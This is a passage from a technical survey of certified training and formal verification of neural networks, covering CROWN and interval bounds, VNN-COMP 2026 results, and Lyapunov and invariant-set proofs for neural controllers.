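Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues use to make CROWN-IBP's backward pass independent of the number of classes, starts from another way of writing the cross-entropy. If f_t is the score of the correct class t, then

loss = ln S, where S = Σⱼ e^(f_j − f_t),

and the sum includes the correct class itself. The logarithm always increases, so an upper bound on S gives an upper bound on the loss. We can treat the exponentials and their sum as extra layers at the end of the network. The exponential function is convex, so its chord is a valid upper line. After this replacement, S is a single weighted sum of the scores, so one row of coefficients is enough.

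Verifying the trained network still requires bounding every margin, but only once, whereas training calculates the loss for every image in every epoch. According to Lyu and colleagues, loss fusion allowed Xu and colleagues to train large networks on Tiny ImageNet and the reduced version of ImageNet.

Lyu and colleagues also quote results from Xu and colleagues for four large architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Interval training gave verified errors of 69.56% to 70.41%, and CROWN-IBP training gave 66.62% to 68.25%. CROWN-IBP's advantage of 2 to 3 points is therefore not specific to one architecture. These networks did no better overall than the simpler one of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, so greater size or complexity did not solve the main problem.

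### Why looser bounds can train better

CROWN-IBP training mostly ends with interval bounds, and training with CROWN's tighter bounds throughout usually gives worse results. This is surprising because, if one method's bounds are always at least as tight as another's, it verifies at least as many images using the looser method's best weights. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) state this argument as a theorem in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. A perfect training procedure could therefore never do worse with the tighter method, so the problem must lie in how gradient steps search for weights.

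They trained small networks with five bounding methods and verified each network with the method used to train it. In the table, "tightness" is the area under the curve of verified images against ε on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, so a larger number means tighter bounds. The last two columns give the percentage of test images verified after certified training of convolutional networks, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

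| Bounds used for training | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% | out of memory |

The hBox method substitutes backward like CROWN but uses constant lines for unstable neurons. Only intervals are both continuous and low in sensitivity. They gave the best result in every setting tested except a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP verified 41.1% and intervals verified 40.4%.

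**Continuity** means that a tiny change in the weights never makes the bound jump. CROWN's adaptive rule violates it. For example, if a network has an input x in [−1, 1], a trainable weight w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, its pre-activation ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. When w is slightly below 0, the rule sets the slope to 0 and the lower bound is 1. When w is slightly above 0, the rule sets the slope to 1 and the lower bound is w, which is close to 0. The bound drops by 1 although the network has hardly changed. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent can step over it into a region of worse weights and stay there.

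**Sensitivity** measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by a distance δ in a fixed direction and write the output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For intervals it is 1, so the bound consists of straight pieces. For CROWN and Fast-Lin, each chord has slope u/(u − l), which is a ratio of quantities that depend on δ, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. With two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the calculated upper limit on the degree is 60,000 for CROWN and Fast-Lin and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. Functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient steps get stuck.

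Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of continuity by deliberately loosening the interval method. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount on each side before each ReLU. Another widens it by an amount that jumps between zero and that fixed amount, so its bounds are tighter but discontinuous. When the fixed amount was 2, the continuous version verified 73.4% of MNIST images after training. The discontinuous one verified 78.3% with few jumps, 68.0% with 100 times as many and 11.3% with 1,000 times as many. Tighter bounds therefore improved the result only when there were few jumps.

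This experiment is good evidence that discontinuity can do harm on its own. The comparison between the five methods is weaker evidence because they differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues could not measure how much each property contributes, and they say the balance may depend on the dataset and network. They also modified the existing methods to improve one property at a time, but this often made another worse, and no modified method did better than interval bounds.

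Zhang, Chen and colleagues had earlier suggested a different mechanism. When they trained with Fast-Lin's bounds, the norm of a layer's weights stayed flat or shrank as ε grew, while under CROWN-IBP training it kept increasing. They conjectured that linear bounds force the weights to be too small for the network to fit the data. The small weights could result from a difficult search rather than being a separate cause, so both explanations may be right.

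### What interval training does to the weights

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains every possible output, divided by the width of the box that interval bounds give. Interval bounds are exact when tightness is 1 and too wide to be useful when it is near 0.

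For a network without activation functions, there is an exact formula. With two layers and the same ε for every input, the two widths are proportional to the row sums of

|W^(2) W^(1)|  and  |W^(2)| |W^(1)|.

The first expression multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative paths can cancel, while the second takes absolute values first. The two agree only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If the product is a d × d matrix with no zero entries, this condition allows only 2d − 1 of its d² signs to be chosen freely. A network with exact interval bounds therefore has much less freedom to fit the data, which helps to explain the loss of ordinary accuracy.

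Networks with random initial weights are far from meeting this condition. With a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the expected tightness of a two-layer linear network is about 0.056, and expected tightness falls exponentially with depth. Mao and colleagues prove that interval training increases tightness, but only for linear networks and under further assumptions about the weights.

They then measured tightness in ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Two of the training methods in the table use intervals only partly. SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it instead of the whole perturbation set. IBP-R adds an interval-bound term with a small weight to adversarial training. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier publications.

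| Training and ε | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Images verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
| IBP-R, 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Intervals, 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
| IBP-R, 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| Intervals, 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

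Interval training made the interval bounds nearly exact at 8/255, while adversarial training left them extremely loose. At 2/255, IBP-R verified 10.7 percentage points more images than interval training, although its bounds were only a small fraction as tight. At 8/255, the two networks with high tightness did better. High tightness is therefore one way to make a network verifiable, but it is not always necessary if a stronger method makes the final check. Mao and colleagues used branch and bound for that check.

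For ReLU networks, the measure is exact only for vanishingly small perturbations, although on a small MNIST network it differed from the true value by less than 0.5% for ε up to 0.05. It describes only how tight interval bounds are on a trained network. It does not explain why training with CROWN's bounds works less well, a question that continuity and sensitivity address.

According to the theory, extra depth reduces initial tightness much faster than extra width, so networks for interval training should be wide and only moderately deep. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the training set stopped improving beyond seven layers but kept rising slowly with width. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network trained with SABR increased the percentage of images verified at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%.

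### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Intervals still dominate training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts them at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods. But the best methods no longer train on interval bounds alone. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes a family of losses that combine them with attacks. One member, CC-IBP, mixes two values of each margin:

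(1 − α) · (margin under attack) + α · (interval bound on the margin).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure interval training. Another member, MTL-IBP, mixes the two losses instead of the margins. For values of α between 0 and 1, the resulting loss is generally not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and neither is SABR's loss. The final guarantee is still sound because a separate verifier proves it after training.

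That verifier usually relies on branch and bound, with much tighter bounds than intervals for each subproblem. CROWN and related methods can compute these bounds. Interval bounds are therefore used in training, where speed and a smooth loss matter most, while linear bounds help to prove properties of the trained network, where tightness matters most.

Ordinary accuracy remains the main weakness. De Palma tries to improve it by distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained, which makes it more accurate but hard to verify. The student learns to reproduce the output of the teacher's last hidden layer, while a certified training loss keeps the student verifiable. The students were more accurate and more robust than networks trained without a teacher, and far easier to verify than the teacher.

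Some of the apparent progress in certified training came from uneven tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out that earlier papers usually reported one setting per method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for verified accuracy. They tuned each method automatically with the same search budget and compared the best trade-offs. Many methods did better than originally reported, and recent advances were smaller than they had seemed, especially for large perturbations. No method was best at every trade-off, but SABR was generally better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

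Running a complete verifier, one that always reaches an answer if it has enough time, on every setting would have taken too long. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ranked the settings during the search using quickly computed bounds from an incomplete method, and kept complete verification for the final assessment.

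## Results from verification competitions and control engineering

The leading verifiers now use CROWN and related methods to compute bounds within branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases when a single bound is too loose. A hard problem can require thousands of bounds, so the time to compute each one matters as well as its tightness.

### Splitting the inputs

Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN usually handles control problems:

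1. Search for a counterexample with gradient steps from many starting points. Finding one settles the question.
2. Bound the output over the whole input box. A positive lower bound proves the property.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and bound the halves. Discard every box with a positive bound and cut the others again.
4. Stop when no boxes remain, when a counterexample turns up in one of them, or when time runs out.

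Smaller boxes give narrower pre-activation ranges, so the bounding lines fit more closely and more ReLU neurons become stable.

The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box, but Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the input i with the largest value of |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is its coefficient in CROWN's linear lower bound and [lᵢ, uᵢ] is its range. If the bound is 3x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0, 4], the values are 3 and 0.4, so their rule cuts x₁ although x₂ has the wider range. An interval-only verifier cannot apply their rule because interval bounds have no coefficients.

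Splitting the input region works best when the network has few inputs. Halving a box along every dimension gives 32 smaller boxes for 5 inputs, but more than 10⁹⁰⁰ for a colour image with 3,072 values, so verifiers usually split neurons instead when working with images.

### Splitting neurons with β-CROWN and GenBaB

Splitting an unstable ReLU neuron into an active case, with pre-activation z ≥ 0, and an inactive case, with z ≤ 0, removes its relaxation error. Each case covers only some of the inputs, but plain CROWN still takes its final minimum or maximum over the whole perturbation set. β-CROWN accounts for the condition on z by adding it to the bound, multiplied by an adjustable number β.

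The small network from the section on tightness shows the effect. It has z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and output y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. In the case z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the output is simply z₁. Its maximum over the whole square is 2.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but z₂ is 0.5 there, so that point does not belong to this case. Since z₂ ≤ 0, we can write

y ≤ z₁ − βz₂ for any β ≥ 0.

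With β = 1, the right-hand side is 2x₂, which is at most 2. This is the exact maximum for the case.

In a deep network, the backward pass adds the β term to a split neuron's coefficient when it reaches that neuron's layer. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so gradient steps can tune β together with the slopes α, hence the name α,β-CROWN.

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes both halves exact, but curved functions have no such point. For tanh on [−1, 2], using CROWN's default lines and tangents at the midpoint where the rule leaves a choice, the area between the upper and lower lines is 1.11. Splitting at 0 reduces the total area to 0.64, splitting at the midpoint 0.5 reduces it to 0.35, and splitting near 0.85 reduces it to 0.25. GenBaB, Shi and colleagues' branch-and-bound method for general functions, computes good split points in advance and stores them in a table. It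 chooses which neuron to split by using existing linear bounds to estimate how much each split would help.

### Many cheap bounds or one expensive bound

Splitting into cases can overcome the convex relaxation barrier, which limits any single bound that treats each activation as a function of its own pre-activation alone. A GPU can bound thousands of cases at once, while linear programs are much harder to batch this way. The number of cases can double with every split, so the approach works only if it proves most cases early.

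Interval bounds need less computation than CROWN, but they improve more slowly as boxes shrink. For smooth activation functions, halving the sides of a small box roughly halves the interval error, while CROWN's error with well-chosen lines falls to about a quarter. Making the error 100 times smaller therefore requires sides 100 times shorter with intervals, but only 10 times shorter with CROWN. With two inputs, this means 10,000 times as many boxes for intervals and 100 times as many for CROWN. With five inputs, the factors are 10¹⁰ and 10⁵.

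Interval bound propagation needs less computation per box than CROWN, but this does not easily make up for its looser bounds. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test set for aircraft collision avoidance, have 5 inputs, 5 outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. On these networks, CROWN needs about 100 times as many multiplications per box as the interval method. With the same amount of arithmetic, the interval method could process 100 times as many boxes, but in five dimensions this makes each side of a box only 2.5 times shorter. Intervals can still suffice if there are few inputs and the property holds by a comfortable margin.

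### How the competition works

VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, tests complete tools on the same problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe its rules, which mostly match those Kaulen and colleagues give for 2025. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer and gets 0 for no answer. Finishing early earns no bonus. For each benchmark, a set of related problems, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

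The teams choose among three equally priced cloud machines. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. In 2026, the time limit was 20 seconds for each sentence-classification problem, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu and an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier.

In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. In 2026, 13 tools competed, with 24 regular benchmarks (3,373 problems) and 6 extended benchmarks (245 problems). α,β-CROWN won both tracks. The table gives regular-track results for seven of the tools.

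| Place | Tool | Main method | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with splitting | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds with splitting | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Logical search combined with network bounds | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
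| 7 | Bright | Linear bounds with splitting | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 13 | Agate | Intervals with input splitting | 0 | 254 | 0 |

A zonotope describes the values in a layer as linear functions of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1, so it keeps some of the links between neurons that intervals lose. Vibecheck combines zonotopes with other methods, including slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

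α,β-CROWN beat Vibecheck by 65.4 points, or less than 3%. More than half of this margin came from traffic-sign classifiers with weights restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, but no tool proved anything, so this part of the margin has nothing to do with tighter proofs. On the extended track, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600 and Vibecheck 574.

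The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose 7 of the 24 regular benchmarks. Participants choose the settings of their own tools, so the ranking partly reflects how well each team tuned its tool to the problems.

### Separating the gain from splitting and from linear bounds

The competition does not isolate what CROWN adds, because it has no version of α,β-CROWN that uses interval bounds instead of linear ones. SuperSimple and Agate come closest to providing that comparison. SuperSimple uses the same bounding library as α,β-CROWN, but it only searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN on the whole problem. Agate combines a search for counterexamples with interval bounds and input splitting. The table gives the number of properties each tool proved on six benchmarks.

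| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | Agate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 59 | 14 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 54 | 85 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 418 | 161 | 162 |
| Digits with realistic distortions | 792 | 64 | 53 | 0 |
| Image classifiers from the CORA team | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 21 | 0 |
| Malware classification | about 4,000 | 121 | 120 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, intervals with splitting proved more properties than CROWN without splitting, while α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, proved 139. On the first three problems that Agate proved, α,β-CROWN took about 1.5 to 1.6 seconds each, compared with 38 to 97 seconds for Agate. On the malware classifiers, splitting added almost nothing because α-CROWN alone proved 120 of the 121 properties.

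These comparisons are only suggestive. Agate is an early program that does not support some network operations, so its zeros may not all come from loose intervals. A late bug also made its counterexamples invalid, which explains its score of 0 but should not have affected the proofs. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN has features besides splitting, such as extra linear constraints that tighten its bounds.

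The total number of proofs also exaggerates the gain from splitting, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet image benchmarks had removed images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining ones, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively.

Some properties remain undecided even with splitting. Ladner and colleagues report a test on six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, an interval-based certified training method. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided, including 14.3% of those for one wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255. The competition used 60 properties from these networks, including 18 that had previously timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved no properties.

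### Curved functions, transformers and network size

The benchmarks also include functions other than ReLU. On the distorted digits, whose networks contain sigmoids, α,β-CROWN and five other tools solved all 72 problems. A harder benchmark checks networks that predict how to run a power grid, using sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 problems, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. SuperSimple solved only 17, which suggests that splitting helps with curved functions too. The competition's benchmark overview lists no network with tanh.

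Transformers remain difficult to verify. One benchmark contains 200 problems on two small vision transformers with two or three layers, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to assess because the benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples, so a wrong proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

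The organisers do not require proofs that another program can check. SobolBox, a tool that estimates output ranges by sampling, received credit for 115 ACAS Xu properties even though its developer calls such results unsound. α,β-CROWN had one incorrect answer or missing counterexample, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. However, the perturbations ranged from one pixel to all 150,528 values in the image, so some properties covered far smaller input sets than others.

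GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. That is almost 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as either of the two vision transformers, which have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The competition therefore provides no evidence that these methods can prove useful properties of large language models.

### Lyapunov functions for neural controllers

Many controllers have only a few inputs, such as a machine's position, angle and speed, which makes input splitting practical. A common task is to prove that a controller returns a machine to rest. Engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which, like energy, is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. If V keeps falling by at least a fixed fraction, the machine approaches rest.

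Let g(x) be the state that follows x, and let B be a box around the resting state. Li and colleagues check that every x in B meets at least one of these conditions for chosen numbers ρ and κ:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the region in question.
- The next state g(x) is in B, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

If the check succeeds, any trajectory that starts in B with V below ρ stays in that region and approaches the resting state. A verifier can treat the controller, the machine's dynamics and V as one computation graph and bound the whole expression.

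Linear bounds are useful here because the same state x appears in both V(g(x)) and V(x). Suppose x lies in [0, 1], the next state is 0.5x, V(x) = x and κ = 0.1. The condition is 0.5x − 0.9x ≤ 0, which CROWN simplifies to −0.4x ≤ 0 and proves without splitting. On [0.5, 1], intervals give an upper bound of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so they fail until the box is split once. On any box [0, w], they give 0.5w, which is positive however small w is, so they never prove the condition on all of [0, 1] without a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, as in one of Li and colleagues' code examples, they succeed after repeated halving produces 36 boxes.

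A harder case in the competition is a controller with six inputs for a simplified quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. None of the other tools, including Agate, which uses intervals and input splitting, proved any of the properties.

Linear bounds can also shrink a box without splitting it. If a linear lower bound is positive on part of the box, the verifier can discard that part. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team introduced Clip-and-Verify, a method based on such bounds. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the team says the method reduced the problem size and total running time for Lyapunov functions by more than 50%. This result directly tests one addition to α,β-CROWN but does not compare linear bounds with intervals.

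Training also has a large effect on verification time. Li and colleagues compare two ways of training a controller and its Lyapunov function for the same kind of drone. The first trains on counterexamples as a search finds them. The second trains directly on α,β-CROWN's bounds over many small boxes and splits boxes where the bounds remain too loose. The model trained with the second method was five times faster to verify.

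### Sets that a controlled machine never leaves

A regulator may want to certify a finished controller without changing it. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the machine never leaves once it starts there. If the set contains no unsafe states, a machine that starts in it remains safe.

To prove that a box is forward-invariant, it is enough to check one time step, because if every state in the box leads to another state in the box, the same holds for all later steps. But the invariant sets of real machines are rarely box-shaped. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network that maps the states to new coordinates, where a fixed cube should be invariant. They use sampled points and attacks to find states that leave the cube, then adjust the network to keep them inside. α,β-CROWN then checks the entire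 cube. If the proof succeeds, mapping the cube back gives an invariant set in the original coordinates, which is usually curved.

The method succeeded for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum with 2 state variables, 20 for a pole balanced on a cart with 4, and 5 for an aircraft with 6. The controllers were small, with 128 neurons each for the pendulum and cart and 24 for the aircraft. For comparison, Song and colleagues adapted a method that normally trains the controller and a Lyapunov function together. It found no invariant sets, but keeping the controller fixed made the test difficult for this method.

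The size of the proved sets varied widely. For the pendulum, the median was 1.307, compared with 1.8 for the target box chosen by experts. For the cart, sizes ranged from 0.033 to 1.348, compared with a target of 0.896. The aircraft sets measured 0.008 to 0.013, about 0.02% of the target of 51.2, although they extended between 16% and 135% of the target length along each axis. On average, an aircraft set filled about 0.3% of the smallest box around it.

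These proofs apply to models that advance in fixed time steps. A guarantee for a real machine, which moves continuously, also requires a bound on what happens between steps and a model that matches the machine closely enough.
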